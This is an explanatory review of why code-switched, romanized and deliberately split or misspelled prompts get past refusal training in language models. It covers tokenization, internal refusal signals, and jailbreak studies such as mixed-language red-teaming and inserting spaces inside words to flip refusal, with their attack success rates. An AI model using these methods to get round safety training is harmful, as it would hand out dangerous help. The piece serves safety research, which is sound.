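# Why code-switched and romanized prompts get past refusal training: tokenization and internal representations

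## Code-switched prompts and how a model comes to refuse

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests. This training works best on standard English. Many models refuse less reliably when a request mixes languages, spells a language such as Hindi in Latin letters, or uses the loose spelling of text messages. Researchers have proposed three explanations, each involving a failure at a different point between the user's text and the first word of the reply.

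### Mixed languages, Latin letters and loose spelling

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. Some papers call it code-mixing. A Hindi speaker might text a colleague *Kal ki meeting ke liye slides ready hain?* ("Are the slides ready for tomorrow's meeting?"). The words *meeting*, *slides* and *ready* come from English, but the grammar is Hindi, so linguists call Hindi the matrix language of the sentence.

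The message is also romanized, meaning that it uses Latin letters for a language usually written in another script. "I like tea" in Hindi is मुझे चाय पसंद है in the Devanagari script, but people often type it on a phone as *mujhe chai pasand hai*. Few people follow formal romanization schemes when they text in Hindi, so they also spell *mujhe* as *muje* or *mjhe*. Arabic speakers use digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, as in *3arabi* ("Arabic"). Languages normally written in Latin letters also have informal phonetic spellings, such as *tmrw* and *gud nite* in English.

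Bilingual people mix languages every day when they write to family, on social media and to chatbots. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) lists Mandarin–English, Vietnamese–English and Indonesian–English as common pairs, and bilingual speech, language lessons and working life as common settings. A weakness on such text therefore affects ordinary users as well as people trying to get past refusals.

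### From text to the first word of an answer

A chat application first wraps the user's message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads. Each token is a word, part of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers build this vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together in a large body of text, so a common English word such as *kitchen* is usually one token, while the romanized Hindi *rasoighar*, which means the same, is likely to be split into pieces, perhaps *ras*, *oi* and *ghar*.

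Each token then selects a row from a table of embeddings, a list of some thousands of numbers that serves as its starting vector. At this stage *ghar* has the same vector whatever stands beside it. Context enters in the layers, of which a mid-sized model has a few dozen. Each layer reads the vector at a token position and adds to it:

vector at position *i* ← vector at position *i* + attention output + feed-forward output

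Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward network processes position *i* on its own. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Layers seldom overwrite this sum outright, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added, and attention can combine the pieces of a split word into one meaning. Splitting a word therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost its meaning.

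At the last position before the assistant's turn, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token *t* with score *s* is exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Suppose only two openings compete, "I can't" and "Here is". If the refusal scores 2 points higher, its probability is 88%; if it scores only half a point higher, its probability is 62%. A model that always picks the top-scoring token, as in most safety tests, will refuse in both cases. A signal for refusal can therefore weaken considerably before any test result changes, and a small further loss can then flip the answer.

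The model adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the process, so the opening of a response influences the rest without fully determining it. In one sample from Yoo and colleagues' study, Meta's Llama 3 70B began to comply and then refused. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another chance to detect harm. Nearly everything researchers know about how refusal works inside a model comes from models that answer straight away.

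### What refusal training adds

Pretraining teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing, and adjusting its weights until it is likely to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal. This training doesn't give the model a rule or a list of forbidden words, so how it responds to a kind of request that was absent from the training examples depends on how far the training generalizes.

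By most accounts, refusal training examples are largely in clean English. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) attributes weak refusal in other languages to safety training that focuses mainly on English. But companies seldom publish the language mix of their refusal data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's overall training data as multilingual "with strong English coverage", but does not give the language mix of the refusal examples.

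Pretraining covers a far wider range of inputs than refusal training does, so a model may understand an input that its safety training never covered. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this "mismatched generalization" in 2023, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Code-switched and romanized prompts fit that description well, but the term does not explain what goes wrong inside the model.

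### The study that brought code-switching into safety testing

Yoo and colleagues ran their red-teaming tests, which attack a system to find its faults before others do, in May and June 2024. They published the final version of the study at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025. They started from MultiJail, an existing set of 315 harmful requests in English with human translations into nine other languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o combined the ten versions of each request into one mixed-language sentence. These sentences contain 7.8 languages on average, and about a fifth of their tokens are English.

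The team put these prompts to ten models, three proprietary and seven open, and had GPT-4o grade every answer on three questions. Success rate, in this study, is the share of answers that the grader rated as breaking ethical, legal or safety guidelines. Refusal rate is the share that contain a refusal phrase. Comprehension is the share that respond to what the user meant, and a plain refusal counts as comprehension. Yoo and colleagues give full figures for six of the models (all in per cent):

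| Model | Success: English | Success: Javanese | Success: mixed | Refusal: English | Refusal: mixed | Comprehension: English | Comprehension: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 98.8 | 52.7 | 94.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 99.2 | 54.2 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 95.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 97.2 | 78.1 |
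| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 94.4 | 52.1 | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 | 96.9 | 53.9 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

Averaged over the six, the success rate is 14.2% in English, 17.0% in Chinese, 21.6% in Korean, 26.0% in Javanese and 30.4% for the mixture. The abstract's figure of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English does not follow from these averages, which show a rise of 16 percentage points, or slightly more than a doubling. The mixture's rate is only about four points higher than that of Javanese alone, so much of the effect may come from the presence of low-resource languages (those with little training text) and less from the mixing itself. A follow-up test by Yoo and colleagues partly supports this. In 160,965 further prompts built from every even-sized combination of the ten languages, success rose with both the number of languages and the share of low-resource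 ones. Even mixtures of only two languages succeeded more often than single-language prompts.

The average refusal rate dropped by 43 points, much more than the success rate rose, so a large share of the answers that stopped being refusals did not become harmful ones. For GPT-4o, refusals and successes on mixed prompts add up to 80%, so at least a fifth of its answers were neither. Comprehension was 67%, which suggests that many of those answers came from misunderstood prompts.

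Comprehension does not explain everything. Of the six models, Qwen 1.5 had both the best comprehension of mixed prompts and the highest attack success rate, so its failures were largely failures to refuse requests it could understand. Claude 3 Sonnet combined good comprehension with very few harmful answers. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had used many of the original English requests in training, since MultiJail draws heavily on an Anthropic dataset. If so, Claude's result is a poor guide to how it would handle requests outside its training data.

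Yoo and colleagues also rebuilt the prompts from machine translations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comprehension rose from 65% to 79%, its refusal rate rose from 53% to 61%, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 23%. They attribute these changes to wording, because the human translators used slang and indirect phrases while the machine used formal, direct ones. If they are right, the vocabulary of a request matters as well as its languages.

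All of this is indirect evidence about everyday code-switching, because people don't normally write sentences in eight languages. The study shows that an extreme form of mixing weakened refusal in 2024 models, and it did not test romanized text. *Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied mixtures independently and found the same tendency. Marx and Dunaiski quote its harmful-response rates as 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4.

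### From the low-resource findings of 2023 to current models

Research on language mixing grew out of a simpler finding about translation. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages greatly raised the rate of harmful answers, to levels comparable to those of far more elaborate attacks. Deng and colleagues, who built MultiJail, found the same pattern that year, and found that models refused requests in other widely spoken languages about as often as in English. Marx and Dunaiski cite a harmful-response rate from that work of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, but don't specify whether the requests were only translated or also carried an added malicious instruction. Deng and colleagues tested both, so the figure should not be taken as the effect of translation alone.

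These findings are out of date for commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 well-translated MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English still had the lowest rate on every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few prompts, there could still be a modest real effect.

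The most recent evidence on mixed prompts comes from *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 190 harmful requests, kept an English sentence frame, and wrote the instruction and the harmful content each in English, Chinese or Spanish, making nine versions of every request. GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests, depending on the version, and Mistral Small 4 refused 73.7% to 88.4%. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, translating the harmful content lowered refusal by about 8 percentage points in Chinese and 7 in Spanish, but the researchers detected no effect from translating the instruction. The weakness now varies across models and, where it remains, is much smaller than in 2024, though Chinese and Spanish are also a far easier test than a mixture of eight languages.

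The companies' reports contain little on this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the answers did not facilitate the harm; with the consumer product's instructions, 99.53% did not. The refusal rates for harmless requests were 0% and 0.34%, respectively. Anthropic pools the seven languages in these figures and reports no test of code-switched or romanized prompts alongside them. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, the pooled failure rate of 5.33% without a system prompt could mean a rate of 37% in one language and none in the rest. Nothing suggests such a concentration, and Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against its predecessor Opus 5 to requests about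 illegal substances.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports in broader terms that the model answered difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer needless refusals. Outside evaluators have begun to provide more detail. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes tests in 18 languages.

Lack of understanding seems a poor explanation for any gap that remains in frontier models, at least in single languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 99.4% of its English score in Hindi and 99.2% in Swahili.

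The problem is worst in open models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, as scored by the automatic classifier WildGuard. Research on mechanisms depends on open models because reading or changing a model's internal values requires its weights. Most internal studies use models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which examines three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, warns that frontier models may work by different mechanisms.

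### How studies count, and what goes wrong

Many papers count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even though the answer may be a translation of the prompt, a comment on its languages, or nonsense instead of real help with the harmful task. Marx and Dunaiski read the answers by hand and sorted them into safe, harmful, and unrelated or invalid. Language had a clear effect on the split among these three categories (p < 0.001), but no significant effect when they compared harmful answers with all the others. A study that counted non-refusals might have reported a safety failure when much of the change came from unrelated or invalid answers.

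Garbled answers can also make a model look safer than it is. In longer conversations, isiXhosa and isiZulu prompts drew fewer harmful answers than English ones, but more gibberish. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low rates to bad translation rather than stronger safety.

Another language model usually grades the answers, and these graders agree more on refusal than on harm. In a pilot for their study, Zhou and colleagues had two judges score the same Gemini answers. The judges agreed on refusal 97.9% of the time, but one rated 6.4% of the answers unsafe and the other 17.4%. This gap narrowed in the main experiment. Human annotators then checked 185 answers. The two judges matched the human labels for refusal on 182 and 183 of them, and for unsafe content on 178 and 177. Yoo and colleagues validated GPT-4o as a grader on 120 answers that one author had marked. They report a correspondence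 of 90.4% on harm, compared with 61.0% for Llama Guard, a dedicated safety classifier. GPT-4o had also written the prompts and was one of the models under test.

Their English baseline shows how much the results depend on the grader. GPT-3.5 Turbo's English answers contained refusal phrases 98.8% of the time and were graded harmful 15.4% of the time, so at least 14% must have been both. Some answers do refuse and then give the harmful detail anyway, but a grader that labels harmless answers as harmful would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own judge, which labelled 61% to 70% of answers to harmless plain-English prompts as successful attacks. Non-English answers add a further risk of grading error, which government bodies are also working on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing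 Exercise* (2025), with participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, aimed to improve methods for evaluating models across languages.

A length limit on answers can distort comparisons between language mixtures. Zhou and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which cut off 10% of one model's answers and affected some mixtures more than others. Quadrupling the cap nearly eliminated the problem.

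Perhaps the most damaging omission is harmless control prompts. Zhang and colleagues define the harm gap as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless requests of the same form and on similar topics. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on text in which look-alike characters replace ordinary letters. In plain text, Llama 3.1 refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. With the substituted characters, it refused 99% of both. If they had tested only harmful prompts, this would have looked like an improvement in safety, even though refusal no longer depended on whether the request was harmful.

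Zhang and colleagues did not test code-switching, where refusal tends to fall rather than rise, but studies of it need the same control. Suppose refusal of harmful requests drops from 95% to 80% when the prompts mix languages. If refusal of harmless requests also drops, from 15% to 0%, the model has become more willing overall and tells the two apart as well as before. If it stays at 15%, the model has become less sensitive to harm. Yoo and colleagues sent harmless mixed-language questions but scored the answers for comprehension, not refusal. Zhou and colleagues included 50 harmless prompts in all nine versions, too few to show whether the differences they found were specific to harmful content.

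### Three explanations and the evidence that could separate them

According to the fragmentation explanation, the tokenizer splits the words that mark a request as harmful into more tokens, or into less familiar ones, and refusal training never taught the model to associate those tokens with refusal.

The weak-signal explanation is that a request outside standard English moves the residual stream too little along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Researchers compute this direction by comparing the model's internal values on harmful and harmless prompts, and a larger value along it makes refusal more likely. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages that includes code-switching and transliteration, gives this explanation for low-resource languages and describes the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered".

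The remaining explanation is that the model can interpret the request well enough to answer it but doesn't treat it as harmful. It may fail to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm but still not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues for the latter.

All three explanations could be true at once. Split words could weaken the recognition of harm, which could in turn weaken the signal for refusal. We can't distinguish the explanations by success rates alone. Rewriting a prompt can show that the new wording changed the answer, but it also changes the number of tokens, their familiarity, the model's understanding and the amount of non-English text all at once. Even Zhou and colleagues' careful design doesn't fully separate these factors. The harmful content averaged 14.3 characters in Chinese and the instruction 5.3, so part of the contrast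 between them may come from the difference in length.

Correlations have a similar weakness. If attacks succeed more often in languages that break into more tokens, scarce training text could be the cause of both. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, can show that those values contain information about harm, but not whether the model uses it. To get causal evidence, researchers have to change something inside the model as it runs. Ablation removes a direction, neuron or feature to see whether behaviour changes. Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another, for instance from the English version of a request into the code-switched one. If removing a component stops a model from refusing in English, the component matters for English refusal. To show that a code-switched request gets through because that component is less active, researchers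 must restore its activity on that request and see the refusal return.

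## How tokenizers split romanized, mixed-script and misspelled words

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). BPE builds its vocabulary from frequency alone, without using meaning or grammar, so small changes in spelling can have large effects on how a word is split.

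### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Developers first train the tokenizer on a large body of text. The program splits every word into characters and counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol throughout the text, then counts again, for many thousands of rounds.

Take a toy training text with only six different words: *water* (8 times), *later* (6), *pan* (5), *her* (4), *cat* (3) and *man* (2). The pair *e*+*r* occurs 18 times, more than any other, so it becomes the first merge. Seven rounds produce this list:

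1. *e* + *r* → *er* (18 occurrences)
2. *a* + *t* → *at* (17)
3. *at* + *er* → *ater* (14)
4. *w* + *ater* → *water* (8)
5. *a* + *n* → *an* (7)
6. *l* + *ater* → *later* (6)
7. *p* + *an* → *pan* (5)

To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Here is what this toy tokenizer does with *water* and with the Hindi word for water, पानी:

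| Input | Form | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | English | water | 1 |
| watter | misspelling | w, at, t, er | 4 |
| pani | romanized Hindi | pan, i | 2 |
| paani | romanized Hindi, another common spelling | p, a, an, i | 4 |
| पानी | Hindi in Devanagari | four single characters | 4 |

The extra *t* in *watter* separates *at* from *er*, so merge 3 can't apply. Merge 4 needs the result of merge 3, so it can't apply either, and the word becomes four tokens instead of one. The extra *a* in *paani* has a similar effect. *Pani* has a low token count only because it contains the English word *pan*.

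The Devanagari count would be higher in most real tokenizers, which start from bytes instead of characters. Each Devanagari character takes three bytes, so a tokenizer with no merges for the script would split the four characters of पानी into 12 tokens.

Real tokenizers behave the same way. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits *tiktoken*, the name of the company's tokenizer library, into *t*, *ik* and *token*. Ghazawi and Simpson (2025) report in *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* that مرحبا ("hello") takes five tokens in models such as Llama and ChatGPT, while the English word takes one.

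Before merging, a tokenizer cuts the text into word-like chunks, and merges cannot cross the cuts. A Hindi word in an English sentence therefore doesn't change how the English words around it are tokenized. But the rule for these cuts can break up Indic words, because Unicode classes many vowel signs as marks, not letters. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares how released tokenizers handle these signs. DeepSeek-V3's rule keeps them attached, but the tokenizer still uses 4.29 tokens per word for Nepali in Devanagari, because its training text contained little Devanagari.

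### Why romanized text splits more than English

A romanized word rarely has one agreed spelling. In *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) asked native speakers of 12 languages how they would write given words in Latin letters, and collected an average of 1.7 to 4.2 spellings per word, depending on the language. The possible spellings multiply across a sentence. *Bollyrics* (2020), a project on generating Hindi song lyrics, counts 64 ways to write *ye jaruri hai* ("it is necessary").

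This variation matters because BPE builds tokens by merging the most frequent pairs of symbols. If people spell a word four ways, each spelling is rarer than the word itself, so BPE is less likely to learn merges for it. Much romanized text is also in private messages, as Roark and colleagues point out, so little of it is available for training.

The merges that do apply were mostly learned from English, and they can produce misleading pieces. *Bollyrics* gives the example of *main*, which means "I" in romanized Hindi. The word gets the same token, and so the same starting vector, as the English adjective. The model can distinguish the two only from the surrounding words.

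### Tokens per word in published tests

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts the tokens that several tokenizers produce for 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English) and for their human English translations. It also counts tokens in romanized Marathi posts, and compares Hindi Wikipedia text in Devanagari with careful romanizations of the same text. In the last column below, a value under 1 means the romanized version needs fewer tokens.

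| Tokenizer | English, tokens per word | Hinglish, tokens per word | Romanized Marathi, tokens per word | Hindi: romanized ÷ Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.40 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 2.37 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.41 | 1.75 | 2.32 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.44 | 1.76 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.14 | 1.08 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.38 | 1.53 | 2.11 | 1.23 |
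| Sarvam-1 | 1.63 | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.76 |

Hinglish splits into more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer tested, but the difference is modest (18% for GPT-4o), partly because the Hinglish posts contain real English words. Romanized Marathi splits even more, but the Marathi posts are not translations of the English ones, so the comparison with English is less exact.

Whether romanized text splits into more tokens than native script depends on the tokenizer. With GPT-4's and Qwen2.5's tokenizers, romanized text needs less than half as many tokens as Devanagari. With GPT-4o's, the counts are close. With the tokenizers that the company Sarvam built for Indian languages, romanized text needs more tokens, because these tokenizers have many merges for native scripts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the same weakness in another tokenizer built for Indian languages.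 Across eight languages, romanized text needed 1.84 times as many tokens as native script, and Tamil needed 5.96 tokens per word when romanized, compared with 2.31 in its native script.

These ratios limit what fragmentation can explain. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits romanized Hindi into fewer pieces than Devanagari, so if a model with this tokenizer refuses a romanized Hindi request less often than the same request in Devanagari, the number of pieces can't be the reason. The romanized pieces could still be less familiar to the model, or more misleading.

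Differences between native scripts are far larger. For the same sentences, GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 1.57 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English, 5.01 times as many in Odia and 13.72 times as many in Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki. GPT-4's tokenizer needs 4.78 times as many for Hindi. Mizo, an Indian language normally written in Latin letters, still needs 1.81 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which is more than Hindi needs. The figures also apply to some newer models, because OpenAI's library assigns GPT-5 the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models kept V3's vocabulary and merges.

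Spelling conventions can affect token counts almost as much as the choice of tokenizer. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, romanized 1,233 Nepali sentences under several schemes, one of which uses capitals to mark certain sounds, as in *nepAla* for Nepal. Lowercasing everything saved 0.35 to 0.41 tokens per word. On the lower-case text, the best and worst of their four tokenizers differed by 0.51 tokens per word.

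### Foreign words, romanized sentences and odd spellings

The tokenizer's effect differs a good deal from one kind of non-standard text to another, though safety papers often treat them all as one kind of input. In *Please buy some paneer on the way home*, the English words keep their normal tokens, and only *paneer* might split into unusual pieces. Because *paneer* has its usual spelling, the same pieces probably appeared in the same order in the model's training data.

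In a fully romanized sentence such as *mujhe chai pasand hai*, more of the meaning depends on unfamiliar tokens, including those that make up the grammatical words. But people write this way every day, so a model trained on web text has had some exposure to the common spellings, though less to rarer ones.

A deliberately odd spelling may be new to the model. OpenAI's tokenizer library splits *craaaazy* into *cra*, *aa* and *azy*, none of which suggests the word by itself. The model has to infer the intended word from the context and the spelling's resemblance to a known word.

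Many laboratory experiments keep the spelling but feed the model a different sequence of tokens for it, for example *c* and *at* instead of *cat*. Ordinary typing doesn't produce such a split, because the tokenizer always splits a given text the same way. The method isolates the effect of token boundaries, but it probably understates the difficulty of a real respelling, which also changes the letters.

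### How early layers rebuild words

When a model combines the pieces of a split word, researchers call it detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They split words that normally have their own token, such as *cats*, into two to five pieces and fed them to the model. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every embedding in the model's table to see whether the closest was the original word's.

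The match rate was 93.2% when a match in any layer counted. This measure is generous because each word gets many chances to match, but the rate in the best single layer was still above 80%. With typos, such as a deleted letter or two swapped letters, the match rate fell to 66% across all layers and about 40% in the best single layer.

Words that never had their own token are a harder case and a closer parallel to romanized text. In Pant and colleagues' sample, between 69% and 81% of romanized Nepali words split into two or more tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words in English by inserting the vector of each word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 77.4% of the words correctly with a vector from at least one layer. It couldn't repeat the other 22.6% with any layer's vector, which suggests that it doesn't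 build a single, complete representation of every word it reads in pieces.

These tests show that the information is present, but not how it gets there. Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this with activation patching in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. In Llama 2 7B, *po*+*or* ends up with nearly the same internal vector as the intact word *poor*, while *err*+*or* ends up far from *error*. Both splits end in the token *or*, so any difference at that position must come from what attention brings in from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, as they count from zero) from the *poor* run into the *error* run. The final vector of the *error* run then moved towards *poor*.

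Across 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. A similar swap between ordinary phrases like *the cat* and *a cat* closed only about 6%, so the effect is largely specific to split words. Busigin and Pinter then used pairs that share their first piece, such as *fo*+*lder* and *fo*+*od*. For these pairs, swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and swapping the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece to form a word.

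All twelve models tested showed this division of labour. Words split into more pieces needed only a few more layers. In Llama 2 7B, most of this processing was complete by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six.

The number of pieces a word is split into is a poor guide to whether the model recovers the word. When *advanced* is split as *ad*+*vanced*, the model predicts almost the same next words as when it is intact. When it is split as *advance*+*d*, which looks more natural to a human reader, the model predicts continuations such as *raft* and *iet*, apparently because it takes the *d* for the start of a new word. Researchers who count tokens without checking how the model interprets them could easily mistake one case for the other.

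Busigin and Pinter could study only English words that have their own token, because they needed the intact word for comparison. Their mechanism may well apply to romanized words, but they did not test it on them.

Later layers also help the model recognize misspelled words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) located the neurons that respond most strongly to typos. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all have many of them in their middle layers, where the model can use the wider context. Gemma 2 also has many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have many in their late layers. If the early layers fail to reconstruct a word, the model may therefore still recognize it from the rest of the sentence.

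### How well models read unusual splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 20 English tests with every question split at random into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal score on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With every character as a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions don't explain these results, because scores held up slightly better on questions that required a written answer.

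Zheng and colleagues also tested models that had only been pretrained. When a question was split into characters, these models often produced garbled text like *I aam glade tio hear*, even when their replies were on topic. The researchers conclude that such a model understands the question but treats it as misspelled text and continues in the same style. Training on instructions and answers stops this. A model's understanding of a question is therefore partly separate from how it responds, even when refusal isn't involved.

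Non-standard tokenization lowers models' scores more outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. Random splits lowered scores by about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. The losses were greater in languages whose text the tokenizer already splits into more tokens. They largely persisted when the new split had nearly the same number of tokens as the normal one, so unfamiliar boundaries lower scores even when the text gets little or no longer.

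Heavy splitting affects a model differently when it has trained on text split that way. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali, out of their main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters, so such splits are normal input for that model. When Pant and colleagues trained three small models to answer in romanized Nepali, Gemma 2 2B split the words least and scored worst, although it was also the smallest model and was pretrained on the least text.

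Pant and colleagues cite a test that, unlike those above, measures how well models understand romanized text as people actually type it, with new spellings and new token splits at once. It used real triage messages in six Indian languages. Models scored 5 to 12 points lower on romanized messages than on those in native script, on a 100-point scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. That loss is real, but much too small to suggest that the models couldn't read the messages.

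## Experiments on whether splitting words weakens refusal

Models can often recover the meaning of a split word. Fragmentation can explain failed refusals only if splitting also weakens refusal while leaving the request clear enough to answer. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) ran the fullest test of this so far in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, breaking up English words in harmful requests to five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They did not test code-switched or romanized prompts, so their results apply to those only by analogy.

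### The logit gap

Researchers call a model's scores for the possible next tokens logits. Li and colleagues reduce them to one number, taken at the first position of the reply:

gap = highest score among refusal words − highest score among compliance words

The refusal words are *I*, *Sorry*, *As*, *No*, *Unfortunately* and *cannot*, and the compliance words are *Sure*, *Okay*, *Here* and *Step*. If *Sorry* scores 21 and *Sure* scores 9, the gap is 12 and the model is likely to refuse. A negative gap means that a compliant opening scores higher. The gap can shrink before any answer changes. It is a rough measure, though, because *I* can begin an offer of help as well as a refusal.

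Li and colleagues took 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and inserted spaces inside words, as in *choc olate* for *chocolate*. The tokenizer has to split the word at the space, but the letters and their order stay the same. In the paper's worked example, adding eight spaces lowered Qwen3 4B's gap from 23 to −5.

| Model | Requests with a positive gap | Gap turned negative | Answers judged fully harmful | Answers judged partly harmful |
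|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3 4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 3 of 41 | 9 of 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 12 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 10 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 5 of 41 | 11 of 41 |

The gap flipped on 80% to 100% of the requests that each model would have refused. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that these high rates mainly show that the search worked, because a program chose the spaces for their effect on the gap. The rates also varied between runs. When the same test was run on the baseline models for their later retraining experiment, which had not been retrained, the gap flipped on only 65% of requests for Llama and 69% for Qwen2.5.

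### How often a flipped gap led to harm

Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 graded 167 answers that four of the models gave after their gaps had flipped. Li and colleagues report that 48% were "genuinely harmful": 18% fully helped with the harmful request, and 30% helped in part, with significant caveats. Of the 189 requests that these four models would have refused, 16% led to fully harmful answers and another 26% to partly harmful ones. Gemini was given only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harm that came later.

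The grader classed the remaining 52% of answers as harmless. Its instructions put refusals, evasions, general information and answers to a different question in this group. Some models misread the request. In two of the paper's examples, Qwen3 4B treated the broken text as a typo or called it unclear.

Li and colleagues compared the gap with actual refusals on 100 requests to each of four models. They report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.84 for the four models pooled. By model, it was 0.98 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen3, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.66 for Qwen2.5, where the gap predicts refusal only weakly.

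Spaces can flip a model's gap less often after training even though the model still refuses few harmful requests. In an early trial, Li and colleagues trained models on the preferred answers in a public safety dataset, many of which partly answer the harmful question. Spaces then flipped the gap 25% to 55% of the time, down from 78% to 92%, but the models refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests.

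### Whether splitting is the cause

A space inside a word adds a token, marks the start of a new word, and can obscure the meaning. Li and colleagues ran several controls to find out which of these effects matters.

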